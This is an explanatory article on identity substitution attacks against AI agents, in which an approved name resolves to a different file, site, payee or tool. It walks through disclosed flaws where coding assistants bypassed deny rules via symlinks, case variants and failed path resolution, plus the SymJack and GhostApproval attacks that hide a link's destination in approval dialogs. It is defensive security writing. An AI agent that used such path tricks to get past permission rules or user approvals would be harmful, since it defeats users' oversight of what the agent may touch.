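# Identity substitution attacks on AI agents, where the target only resembles the approved one

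## How an approved name can lead to the wrong object

In an identity substitution attack, someone approves an AI agent's action on one thing, and the agent acts on another that resembles it. An AI agent is a language model that uses software to do things such as edit files, open websites, send messages and make payments. Some of these actions need permission, and the request for permission names a target. In an attack, the request looks right, but the name leads to a different file, website, payee or tool. The same thing can happen without an attacker.

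Suppose a user tells an agent to email a quarterly report to Alex. The address book lists two people named Alex, one in finance and one in sales, and the user means the one in finance. The agent writes a *tool call*, a structured request to act through software, asking the email program to send the report to "Alex". The call then waits for *approval*, or permission for that call, from a person, a fixed rule or another model that checks the agent's work. Here the user reads "Send report to Alex?" and agrees.

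"Alex" is a *name*, the text a call uses to identify its target. File paths, web domains, account numbers and tool names are also names. The *object* is the thing the call acts on, in this case the inbox that receives the report. Software finds the object by looking up the name, which is called *resolution*. The user approved the name "Alex", and the email program delivered the report to the inbox listed under that name in an address book the user never opened.

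Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, use a request to email an Alex to separate two things that tests of agents often run together: choosing the right tool and choosing the right target. Let $t$ be the tool the agent chose and $t^*$ the correct tool, $\hat{e}$ the target it chose and $e^*$ the intended target. An entity binding failure is then the case

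$$t = t^* \ \land\ \hat{e} \neq e^*.$$

This case passes a test that scores only the choice of tool and the validity of the call. The harm depends on the action. Babu and Indukuri rate opening the wrong document as low risk, sending to the wrong person as high, and deleting or cancelling the wrong item as critical.

### Five forms

Two people who share a name are a simple case. The table gives the five forms that recur in the evidence on agents.

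| What the approver sees | What the call acts on | Why the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| The web address of a familiar site | A site at another domain, perhaps under a stranger's control | Lookalike domain: the two addresses differ by a detail that readers overlook, but to a computer they are unrelated |
| A file path that no rule forbids | A file that a rule was meant to protect | Aliased path: one file has several valid spellings, and the rule covers only some of them |
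| A path inside the project folder | A file elsewhere on the machine | Symbolic link: an entry in the file system redirects to another path |
| A known colleague or payee | Someone else's inbox or account | Lookalike recipient: two recipients share a name, or share the part of a long address that the screen shows |
| A tool, file or link that someone approved earlier | Whatever now stands behind that name | Changed object: the object behind the name is new and the name is the same |

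Some lookalikes depend on *homoglyphs*, characters that look like others but have different codes. Aliased paths work differently, usually by getting past an approval rule. A rule that blocks a file under one spelling of its path lets the same file through under another, unless the software first converts every path to its *canonical path*, the form left after resolving all links, aliases and relative parts.

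### Three points of failure

The wrong object can enter before, during or after the approval.

An agent can pick the wrong object before it makes the call. It may search the address book for Alex, find two entries, and write the address of the Alex in sales into the call when the user meant the other one. Babu and Indukuri gave five models tasks with colliding names, and models that had to act without the option of asking chose a wrong target in 20 percent of runs. When the request and the records leave more than one candidate, the agent should ask the user. Babu and Indukuri count any action in such a case as unsafe, even one that reaches the right person, because the user didn't say enough to identify anyone.

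A name can already point to the wrong object when the user approves it. For example, the dialog shows "Alex" and the user thinks of Alex in finance, but the call contains the address of Alex in sales. Lookalike domains work the same way, as do symbolic links that existed before the agent asked for approval. Anyone who resolves the name at that moment can find the true target, so a better display could in principle prevent the mistake.

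No display can prevent a name from being reassigned after the user approves it. Suppose the user sees the full address, checks that it belongs to the Alex in finance, and approves the email. Before the email is sent, an administrator reassigns that address to a new employee. The screen was accurate when the user read it, but the email goes to the wrong person. The remedy has to apply to the name itself or at the moment of execution, and it doesn't help a user who misread the address.

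### The condition for a sound approval

Write $R(n, t)$ for the object to which the name $n$ resolves at time $t$. Let $t_a$ be the time of the approval, $u$ the object the approver understood the name to mean, and $o$ the object on which the call finally acts. The approval is sound if

$$u = R(n, t_a) = o.$$

The object the approver had in mind, the object the name led to at approval, and the object the call acted on must all be the same. If the software looks the name up again when it acts, at time $t_x$, then the call acts on $o = R(n, t_x)$, the object the name $n$ leads to at that time. This is the object the name led to at approval only if nothing has redirected the name in between.

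In the example, $u$ is the inbox of the Alex in finance. The left-hand equality fails if "Alex" resolved to the inbox in sales when the user agreed. The right-hand equality fails if "Alex" resolved to finance at that point and the administrator then reassigned the address. Two errors can also cancel out. If "Alex" resolves to sales at the approval and someone then corrects the address book, the report reaches finance, but only by luck, because the approval was unsound.

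The condition does not guarantee that the action is what the user wanted. Suppose a second employee reviews the call, sees that it goes to the Alex in sales, and approves it. All three objects agree, but the report goes to the wrong person. An approver can catch the agent's own mistake only by knowing what the user meant, and a fixed rule that approves calls generally lacks that information.

Whether a changed object counts as a substitution depends on what the approver relied on. A price can change after an agent has decided to buy, while the product and the button stay where they were. A tool can keep its name and owner but get new instructions. A *stable identity* is an identifier that cannot come to refer to a different object. The usual example is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. Any edit produces a new hash, so an approval tied to a hash lapses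 with the first edit. That seems right for a script that someone has inspected line by line, but it would be useless for a document that colleagues edit all day, and an inbox has no contents that could serve as its identity.

### The check-to-use gap

The interval from $t_a$ to $t_x$ is a case of the *check-to-use gap*, the time between checking a target and acting on it, during which it can change. Security engineers know it as "time of check to time of use". Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the fault for agents that operate a web browser. They write $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ for the element or value to which an action $a$ refers when the page is in state $s$. With $s_c$ the state at the check and $s_u$ the state at the use, the agent is vulnerable when

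$$s_c \neq s_u \ \land\ \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

Under this definition, a change to a page is harmful only if it moves the target of an action the agent has already chosen.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of an *atomic* check and use, a single step that nothing can interrupt. After the agent looks at the page, the model takes seconds or longer to respond, and the page keeps running its own scripts in the meantime. File systems had the same problem long before agents did. A program checks a path and then opens it, but someone who can rearrange the folders between those two steps can change which file the path leads to. The usual fix is to get a handle, a direct reference to the file itself, early on and use it for every later operation. Capabilities, which are references that carry the right to use the object they designate, build on the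 same idea.

With agents, the gap also opens between one tool call and the next. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite that simulates banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. It covered only the 66 tasks that need at least two calls, since a single-call task cannot have this gap. Lilienthal and Hong marked 56 of them by hand as open to attack because one call reads something and a later call assumes it has not changed. When an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out the tasks, 12 percent of its runs contained this fault. In the chat setting, the average gap between the two calls was 1.7 seconds. Combining the calls into one operation cut it to 0.07 seconds, so the model had spent nearly all of the gap reading one result and deciding what to do next.

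Human approval lengthens the check-to-use gap. Someone who takes five minutes to answer a dialog adds five minutes, and a standing permission such as "always allow this tool" leaves the gap open for as long as the permission lasts. The tool's name can then become a *stale handle*, a name still trusted after the object behind it has changed. There is little research on this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, places only two papers in its category for the check-to-use gap.

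### Accidents, attacks and what agents add

Jiang and colleagues found an accidental case on the homepage of *Forbes*. After the page loads, the agent picks a spot to click so that it can go on reading. An advertisement then slides over that spot, and the click opens the advertisement. A hostile site can produce the same effect by timing its own changes. The attacker in their study controls only a website that the agent visits, not the model, its instructions or the user's computer.

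An accident and an attack can leave the same record of a valid call with a genuine approval. The accident rate reflects how often names collide or pages shift in ordinary use. An attacker chooses the name, the moment and the victim, so a low accident rate is little evidence that an agent will withstand an attack.

These problems predate agents, but agents make them worse. An agent can finish a chain of calls before a person notices that an early one reached the wrong target. Jiang and colleagues also point out that when an advertisement slides over a button, a person who sees it waits, while an agent clicks where it had planned to.

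Agents also read text written by strangers. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that comments, bug reports, web pages and replies from tools all become instructions when an agent reads them. An attacker who can write in any of those places may be able to supply both the misleading name and the object behind it. The cheat sheet also warns that a tool's definition can change after the initial approval if the tool reaches the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software.

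The person who approves an action often sees only a summary written by the agent or the surrounding program, not the call itself. MITRE's *CWE-451*, an entry on misleading displays in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes an example of a program that asked permission to use a file. The program removed certain invisible control characters from the filename in the dialog but kept them in the name it used, so the user could grant access to the wrong file. Some disclosed flaws in coding assistants are also mismatches between the path shown on the screen and the file on the disk.

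### How the public catalogue classes these faults

The catalogue is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), run by the US non-profit MITRE. Each entry describes a recurring kind of mistake rather than a bug in one product, and general entries branch into narrower ones. Version 5.0, released on October 28, 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The five forms fall into three branches.

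One branch of these weaknesses concerns how names resolve, and its parent entry is MITRE's *CWE-706*. It covers a name that resolves to something outside the "intended control sphere", roughly the set of things the program was supposed to reach. *CWE-59* covers symbolic links, where a filename is a link to an unintended resource. *CWE-41* covers aliased paths, where one object has several names, and distinguishes them from path traversal, where the manipulated name leads to a different object. *CWE-386* covers stale handles, where a constant name can resolve to different objects over time.

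The second branch concerns timing and includes the gap between check and use, which MITRE catalogs as *CWE-367*. The entry explains that checking a file by name doesn't guarantee that the later operation will use the same file, because the operation looks up the name again and it may by then refer to another file. It also notes that symbolic link faults and timing faults can each occur without the other. A link already in place misleads the approver during the approval, while one that appears later redirects the name after it has been approved.

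The third branch is displays. MITRE's *CWE-1007*, on homoglyphs, falls under CWE-451, which also covers cut-off filenames and overlays. CWE-1007 deals with lookalike hostnames and usernames, so it covers many lookalike domains and some lookalike recipients.

The agent that picks the wrong Alex fits none of these entries well. Both people are in the address book, so the call stays inside the intended sphere. The name contains no lookalike characters, and nothing changed between the check and the use. The agent misread an ambiguous request, while the catalogue's entries on names and displays cover problems that arise after someone has chosen a name.

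In April 2026 MITRE added a list for AI developers called *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. The first version had 17 weaknesses, including path traversal and prompt injection, in which a model treats outside text as instructions. It included none of the entries on links, aliased paths, stale handles, timing, homoglyphs or misleading displays. A developer who used only that version would have checked whether a path could lead outside its folder, but might not have checked whether a file inside the folder was a link. MITRE expects to update the list often, and notes that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from weaknesses common to most kinds of software.

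## Disclosed flaws in how coding assistants handle file paths

MITRE's first list for AI developers left out links and aliased paths, but researchers have found both kinds of flaw in well-known *coding assistants*, agents that edit a software project's files and run commands on the developer's computer. Users usually want the assistant to stay inside one folder, the *workspace*, and to leave certain files in it alone. The assistant enforces these limits by checking the path in each tool call.

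### One file, many paths

A path gives directions through folders to a file, and different paths can lead to the same file. Some contain relative parts, such as the two dots that mean "go up one folder". In *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, an article on the Go programming language's blog, Neil (2025) warns that an attacker who controls part of a filename can use these dots to get out of the folder the program was meant to stay in. The article also introduces a defence, discussed below.

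A symbolic link redirects a file path to another location, but nothing in the path shows this. Links have many legitimate uses, such as letting two projects share one folder. Git, the system most developers use to share code, stores links alongside ordinary files, so a downloaded project can contain a link made by a stranger.

Other aliases come from how file systems compare names. Windows and macOS normally ignore capitalization, while Linux normally doesn't. Unicode, the standard that gives each character its code, allows an accented letter to be either one character or a plain letter followed by an accent, and some file systems accept both forms for the same file. Windows can also give a file with a long name a second, shorter name for old programs.

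Software that compares paths as text can therefore go wrong in two ways. Write $C(p)$ for the canonical path of a path $p$, and suppose that a rule forbids the path $d$. A text comparison blocks $p$ only when $p = d$. To protect the file, the rule has to block every path for which

$$C(p) = C(d).$$

A rule that permits a folder $F$ can wrongly accept a path $p$ that starts in $F$ but leads outside it through a link or a relative part such as `..`. The rule should check whether the canonical path $C(p)$ lies inside $C(F)$. The conversion to canonical paths has to follow the disk's naming conventions, since two spellings can refer to one file on a Mac and two files on a Linux server.

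### Checks that compared text

In July 2025 the MCP project corrected two flaws in its filesystem server, a program that lets an agent read and write files in folders the user has listed. Both have entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of flaws in particular products. Cymulate, the security company that discovered them, explains that the server checked only whether a requested path began with the text of a permitted folder's path. A neighbouring folder passed this test if its longer name started with the same letters. This flaw could be exploited without an alias, because the check treated two separate folders as one. Comparing whole folder names, one level at a time, prevents it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) advises users to upgrade to version 2025.7.1, which fixes it.

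Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent, made the opposite mistake and treated one file as two. It protected certain sensitive files from the agent, including one that configures MCP. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025), the check for these files was case-sensitive in versions up to 1.6.23. On a disk that ignores case, a path with different capitalisation passed the check and still reached the protected file. An attacker who had planted instructions in text that the agent read could then change the file and run code on the machine. MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025) rates the severity at 8.1 out of 10. According to the security company Lakera, version 1.7 fixed the flaw by normalising paths and ignoring case when comparing them.

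A month later, Cursor had another disclosed flaw that allowed sensitive files to be modified. GCVE's *CVE-2025-64108* (2025) attributes it to path quirks of NTFS, the standard Windows file system. A developer who checks paths by comparing text has to anticipate every kind of alternative spelling, and fixing one kind leaves the others open. The developer can avoid this by using the file system to find which file a path leads to.

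### Checks that overlooked links

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, lets users write deny rules for files it must not open. OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) reports that versions before 1.0.120 did not account for links when checking these rules, so the assistant could open a forbidden file if it had access to a link to it. Anthropic released a fix, but nearly the same flaw came back. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) reports that all versions before 2.1.7 could read a forbidden file through a link without triggering the rule.

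Neither record explains the repetition. One plausible reason is that an assistant can reach a file in many ways, such as reading, editing and searching, and developers have to add the same check to each. MITRE's record rates the 2026 flaw at only 2.3 out of 10, but it is still a clear failure of permission, since nobody misread a prompt. The user had refused access to an object in advance, and the software applied the refusal to only one of the object's names.

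AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (June 23, 2026) covers Language Servers for AWS, the software behind the Amazon Q Developer assistant in four families of code editor. Versions before 1.69.0 did not validate symbolic links. When a user opened a workspace containing a maliciously crafted link, the link could resolve to a file outside the boundary the user had agreed to trust. Version 1.69.0 fixed the flaw, and AWS offered no workaround for people who could not update.

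### Lookups that failed

A program that checks for links can still write to the wrong file if it mishandles a failed check. Before Cursor's agent wrote a file, it computed the canonical path to confirm that the target was inside the workspace. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) reports that when this computation failed, either because the target did not exist or because the agent lacked permission to read the path, the agent used the original path, which appeared to be inside the workspace, and wrote without approval. A link could therefore redirect the write to any location where the user had write permission. Replacing the helper program that confines Cursor's commands to a *sandbox*, a restricted environment, would let later commands run unconfined. MITRE's record rates the flaw 9.3 (critical). Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.

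A year earlier, the second of the MCP filesystem server's two flaws had also let requests through after an error in the step meant to check whether they were safe. The server tried to resolve links, but Cyber Security News' *Anthropic’s MCP Server Vulnerability* traces the bypass to the code that ran when resolution raised an error. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) recommends upgrading to version 2025.7.1, the same fix as for the text-comparison flaw.

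Claude Code had a related flaw that arose from two processes with different permissions. GCVE's *Claude Code* explains that commands inside the assistant's sandbox could create links to places outside the workspace. The sandbox stopped those commands from writing through the links, but the main program ran outside the sandbox. When it later wrote to a path within such a link, it followed the link without asking the user. Neither process alone could have written outside the workspace. Anthropic treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it in version 2.1.64.

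### Approvals of a hidden destination

In May 2026 the security company Adversa AI published an attack that works even though the assistant asks for permission. SecurityWeek's *‘SymJack’ Attack Turns AI Coding Agents Into Supply Chain Attack Delivery Systems* describes how a hostile project gets the assistant to request approval to copy a harmless-looking file into a documentation folder. The prompt doesn't show that the destination is a link to the assistant's own configuration. Once the developer agrees, the copied file registers a hostile MCP server, and the attacker's code runs the next time the assistant starts. The attack worked on every command-line assistant Adversa tried, from five companies in all.

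Wiz, a security company owned by Google, disclosed a closely related problem in July 2026 under the name GhostApproval. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* lists the six assistants in which Wiz demonstrated it: Claude Code, Amazon Q Developer, Cursor, Google Antigravity, Augment and Windsurf. A project contained a link that looked like one of its normal files but pointed to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. When the developer asked for edits, the assistant followed the link, and in the worst case the attacker gained remote control of the machine.

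Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that in several of the tools, the agent had already resolved the path to its sensitive destination while the dialog still showed the harmless filename. In the condition for a sound approval, $R(n, t_a) = o$ held because the name led to the same object at the approval and at the write. However, the user had a different object $u$ in mind, and the dialog gave them no reason to doubt that $u$ was the target.

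The table sets out how the vendors responded, as SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine reported it when each disclosure came out.

| Vendor | Response to Adversa's report | Response to Wiz's report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rejected as out of scope; a few weeks later, Claude Code began to show the real destination | Does not regard it as a vulnerability; had added protections before the report |
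| Google | Rejected, because explicit approval by the user makes this intended behaviour | Confirmed and fixed |
| Cursor | Declined, as an issue it already knew about | Confirmed and fixed |
| AWS | Not among the products tested | Confirmed and fixed |
| Augment, Windsurf | Not among the products tested | Acknowledged the report, no fix at publication |
| GitHub, xAI | No response at publication | Not among the products tested |

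Google and Cursor turned down one report and acted on the other, although in both attacks a developer could approve a path without seeing where it led. Adversa's attack used a copy command and Wiz's used an edit, which may be why the vendors treated them differently. Cursor also reversed its decision on the flaw in its fallback. The security company Cato Networks reported that flaw in February 2026. According to Anti-Abuse, Cursor rejected the report within four days because its *threat model*, the vendor's account of the attacks its product should withstand, did not cover misuse of MCP servers. Cursor reopened the report after Cato escalated it. The fix shipped on April 2, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws*.

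### The dispute over responsibility

Anthropic told Wiz that the case falls outside Claude Code's threat model because a user who trusts a folder and then approves an edit in it is responsible for that decision. The company also said that, after an internal review, it had added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, which shipped in February, days before Wiz submitted its report.

A serious argument for this position is that the decision that matters is whether to trust the folder. Claude Code asks users this before it starts work there. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396* (2025) notes that a yes allows Claude Code to execute files in the folder without further confirmation. An attacker who controls the contents of a trusted folder may therefore not need a link. On this view, a clearer dialog later would do little for a user who has already let a hostile project run code.

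The same advisory also supports the opposing view. Anthropic issued it because the trust prompt "did not properly document" what a yes would permit, and the company rewrote the prompt. Anthropic therefore accepted in 2025 that consent to trust a folder depends on an accurate description of the consequences. Wiz asked for the same standard in the dialog for approving a single edit, arguing that human approval protects people only if they receive accurate information and is otherwise a formality. AWS also differed from Anthropic on what counts as a vulnerability. Its bulletin about its language servers includes a companion flaw in which commands from a project's configuration files could run automatically. AWS classed this flaw as a vulnerability even though the user had to trust the workspace first.

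The disagreement resumed in November 2026 over the Claude Code extension for Visual Studio Code. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* that a security researcher had found that the extension asks for approval when a symbolic link leads out of the workspace, but shows only the link's path inside the workspace. By then, Claude Code's command-line version showed the real destination and warned when it was outside the trusted folder. The researcher said that version 2.1.322 of the extension, which has more than 30 million installations, still did neither.

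Anthropic closed that report as "informative", a label for submissions it does not treat as vulnerabilities. According to the researcher, the company replied that the dialog is a sufficient safeguard by itself, that the details it displays are not part of the security control, and that symbolic links fall outside the threat model for permissions. The researcher objected that the public rules of Anthropic's reporting programme contain no such exclusion, and asked why the extension requests approval to follow a link if opening a folder already means trusting every link inside it.

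That question is hard to answer on Anthropic's terms. If trusting the folder also means trusting the links in it, the extra dialog has no purpose. If it doesn't, the user is deciding whether to let the assistant go outside the folder, and can't decide sensibly without knowing where the link leads. Anthropic has a stronger argument about severity, because a hostile project that the user has trusted can do damage in other ways.

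Even that argument weakens when the contents of a trusted folder change. In the researcher's example, reported by 송, an attacker takes over one engineer's account and adds a link to a shared project. Colleagues receive the link the next time they synchronise their copies, long after they answered the question about trust, so the folder's name now refers to contents they never approved. The researcher also pointed out that in some permission modes the extension can rename files in the workspace without asking, so a user cannot rely on recognising a link by its name.

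### Resolve before asking

Wiz and Adversa both advise vendors to resolve links before the software decides on permission. The assistant should compute the canonical path, check it against its rules, and show the user that same path in the dialog. Otherwise, the user may approve a path that was never checked. Wiz also recommends a conspicuous warning whenever a write would land outside the project. Adversa adds that assistants should treat command-line file operations as writes, with the same checks as their own editing tools, because its attack used a copy command.

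The researcher in the November case recommends that, until the extension changes, users resolve a displayed path in a terminal and refuse the request if the result lies outside the workspace. This works, but users have to do by hand what the command-line version does automatically. Even an accurate dialog can fail because of *approval fatigue*, the habit of agreeing to prompts without reading them.

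### Refuse when resolution fails

The flaws in Cursor and the MCP server show why software must stop an operation when an error prevents it from determining where a path leads. Without knowing the destination, it can't tell whether the path is safe, even if it checks the path's original text.

This rule is hard to apply to new files, because a path to a file that doesn't exist yet has nothing to resolve to, and software that refused every such path could never create a file. The software can instead resolve and check the folder that will hold the file, then create the file there under a plain name with no folders or relative parts. If that name already belongs to a link whose target doesn't exist, the software should stop, since writing through the link would create a file at the link's destination. Cursor's fallback failed when a missing target could have meant either a harmless new file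 or a link out of the workspace.

### Open once and keep the handle

Even a correct canonical path can become wrong after the software computes it. If the program checks the path and later opens it by name, someone can swap a folder for a link in between. The remedy is to open the file once, keep the handle the operating system returns, and use it for every later check and write. The handle still refers to the same file if someone renames that file or puts another in its place. In the notation of the soundness condition, the program looks up $R(n, t_a)$, keeps the result, and never has to look up $R(n, t_x)$.

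A program needs the operating system's help to open a file safely. Modern Unix systems have a call, openat, that opens a file relative to a folder the program already holds by handle, so a swap higher up in the folder tree makes no difference. But according to Go's design proposal for safer file functions, openat by default still accepts absolute paths, as well as relative path components and links that lead out of the folder. Linux has a stricter version, openat2. With its RESOLVE_BENEATH option, the kernel (the core of the operating system) returns an error if any step of the path would leave the starting folder. The kernel checks the path and opens the file in a single call, so the program has no gap between the two to protect.

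The main limit of openat2 is that it works only on Linux, with kernel version 5.6 or later. *filepath-securejoin*, a library for Go programs, uses it where the kernel is new enough, with another option, RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, which treats the chosen folder as the root of the file system. An absolute link that would normally lead out of the folder then resolves to a location inside it. This keeps access within the folder, but the path can lead to a different file from the one an ordinary lookup would find, so a dialog has to resolve the path with the same option as the write.

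Since release 1.24, Go has offered a more portable version called os.Root. A program opens a folder as a root and then opens files only through that root. Go's documentation says that os.Root's functions return an error if any part of a filename refers to a location outside the root. They follow links that stay inside the root but reject all absolute links. They don't stop a program from crossing into another file system mounted inside the folder, or from following a Linux bind mount, which makes one folder appear at a second location. They also don't block device files or the special files under /proc, where Linux exposes information about running programs. An assistant that handles hostile projects may need separate checks for these.

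os.Root is also not enough to enforce an approval, because it is designed to confine a program to a folder, not to control which file in the folder the program reaches. It will follow a link from one project file to another, even though the user may have approved a change only to the first. Confinement to the workspace would not protect the file that Cursor protected with its letter-case check when that file is inside the project. The assistant still has to identify the exact file, show it to the user, and act through a handle to it.

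Many editors save a document by writing a new file and moving it over the old one. If that happens while the software holds a handle and a person reads the dialog, the handle still refers to the old file, and the approved edit is lost with it. Before writing, the software should compare the handle with the file now at that path and ask again if they differ. The handle doesn't show whether another program has changed the file's contents in the meantime, so an approval that depends on the contents also needs a hash or *effect binding*, which ties the approval to the exact action and target.

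### Frequency and exploitation

Case reports show that a mistake is possible and how a vendor corrected it, but not how common such mistakes are. Wiz and Adversa tested popular products with a technique they expected to work, rather than a random sample of assistants or of the tasks people give them. The number of entries in a vulnerability catalogue also depends on policy about what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic's prompts that hid a destination have no entry of their own if the company doesn't consider them one, while a narrower error in its deny rules has produced two. Counting is harder still because reports overlap. Infosecurity Magazine links Cursor's entry for the failed lookup to GhostApproval, and SecurityWeek links the same entry to Cato's research.

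There is even less evidence on whether attackers have exploited these flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds an assessment to many CVE records, listed exploitation as "none" for the link flaws in the MCP server, Claude Code's deny rules and Cursor. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) shows that CISA assessed the MCP flaw 20 minutes after publication. CISA assessed the Claude Code flaw after 90 minutes and the Cursor flaw after about 15, so these entries show only that it knew of no attacks on the day of disclosure.

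Later data for Cursor are consistent with this. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) gives an estimated probability of exploitation below 1 percent and shows that the flaw is not in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. However, the estimate comes from a statistical model, and the catalogue can include only flaws that someone has noticed being exploited. A write through a hidden link may appear in the logs as an ordinary edit that the user approved.

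Databases of AI incidents can also overstate harm. OECD's *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants*, an entry in the organisation's public monitor, classes Wiz's discovery as an "AI incident" on the grounds that the flaw directly harmed property. The entry identifies no victim, and its explanation is labelled "AI generated". The attack was a proof of concept that Wiz demonstrated in its own tests, so it would be a mistake to count the entry as a real break-in.

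## Incidents in which a trusted name came to mean something else

A hidden link misleads the user at the moment of approval. A stale handle is spelled correctly and leads to the intended object when the user approves it, but it leads to a different object by the time the software acts.

A trusted name can come to mean something else in three ways. An owner gives up an account name and a stranger registers it. An owner or intruder moves a label, such as a version number, to a new object. Or somebody edits the contents while the name and its owner stay the same.

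The evidence of harm is stronger here than for file paths, because attackers have used moved labels to steal credentials from real projects. Those attacks hit ordinary software automation, not AI agents, but the automation had the same weakness as an agent with a standing permission. Someone approved a name once, and the software looked it up again on every run.

### An approved server with a new command

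The clearest case involving an AI agent is another flaw in Cursor. A project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, with a name for each and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve a server the first time it appeared. Research at the security company Check Point found that Cursor attached this approval to the server's name alone (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025, *CVE-2025-54136*). Anyone who could edit the shared project could replace the command under an approved name, and Cursor would run the new command each time a colleague opened the project. The swap happened "without triggering any warning or re-prompt", according to Cursor's advisory (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The flaw has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

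Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on July 29. In Check Point's tests of that version, any change to a server's entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval request.

The repaired check compares text exactly. Exact comparison caused Cursor's letter-case flaw, but it is the safe choice for approvals because a mismatch only triggers another approval request. However, harmless edits also trigger requests, which adds to approval fatigue.

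The new check compares the text of the configuration file, but the command in that file is itself only a name for a program. If someone updates the program and leaves the command alone, the text still matches, so Cursor would not request approval again.

MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) classes the flaw as command injection, a general category for software that lets attackers run commands. The catalogue also has categories for names that come to refer to something else and for things that change between being checked and being used, but this record lists neither. A count of such flaws by category would therefore miss one of the best examples.

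### Version tags that moved

GitHub, a site where developers share code, has a service called GitHub Actions that runs automated jobs, such as testing every change to a project. These jobs use ready-made components from other projects. A job usually refers to a component by its name and a *tag*, which is a label such as "v4". The tag points to a *commit*, a recorded state of the component's files. GitHub looks up the tag each time the job runs, so a developer who writes "v4" approves any commit the tag later points to, as well as the current one.

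Owners have good reasons to move tags. *What should @v1 mean?* (Houwing, 2026) treats "v1" as an alias that the component's author has to maintain. When the author fixes a bug and moves "v1" to the fixed version, every user gets the fix without doing anything. An intruder who gains control of the tag can deliver malicious code the same way.

In March 2025, an intruder compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a popular component that detects which files a change affects. According to Gooding (2025), in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack Puts Thousands of Projects at Risk*, the intruder gained access to the component's project, probably with a stolen credential. On March 14 and 15, the tags from v1 to v45.0.7 pointed to a single malicious commit, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066*, so users who had deliberately stayed on an old version got the same code as everyone else. The code wrote the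 jobs' passwords and access keys into their logs, which outsiders can often read when a project is public.

Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-30066* puts the scale at more than 23,000 projects. That figure probably counts projects that used the component, since a project could lose secrets only if one of its jobs ran during those two days. Users were unlikely to notice the change because their own files had not changed. The security company StepSecurity discovered the attack when it saw unexpected network traffic.

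The maintainers reversed the changes and released a repaired version, 46.0.1. Restoring the tags couldn't undo the theft of secrets, so CISA told affected organisations to replace them all in its alert on the attack (2025). CISA also suggested that the compromise of another component, reviewdog/action-setup, may have made the attack possible. The period it gave for auditing that component was less than two hours on March 11. CISA added both compromises to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

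A year later, an attacker did the same to Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634*, which reproduces the maintainers' advisory, reports that on March 19, 2026 the attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags on trivy-action, which runs the scanner, and all seven on setup-trivy, which installs it. The exposure lasted about 12 hours for trivy-action and four for setup-trivy.

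Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the malicious code stole credentials before running the usual scan, so the jobs produced the output users expected. The replacement commits also carried the authors, dates and messages of the originals, which made the project's history look right at a glance.

Aqua had disclosed an earlier break-in on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but it did not replace them all at once, and the attacker kept access. Trent (2026), in *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks*, mentions estimates that the wider campaign exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials and reports that two of its operators were arrested in August.

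### Names that changed owners

Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models, identifies each model by its author's account name and a model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an author deleted an account, anyone could register its name and publish a different model at the old address.

Deleting an account usually gives users some warning, because requests for its models fail until somebody registers the name again. Users get no such warning if the models were transferred first. When one company buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs that use the old address keep working. If the company then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes precedence over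 the redirect, and users see no interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial services that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both still listed models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names, uploaded a model containing their own code, and deployed it through the service. Both times they gained access to the environment running the model, and they removed the code afterwards. Vertex AI had marked its listed models as verified, which meant only that Google had confirmed the model could run there.

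A search of public code on GitHub found thousands of projects that referred to reusable names, including some well-known ones. These projects were at risk, but the only takeovers in the study were the researchers' own.

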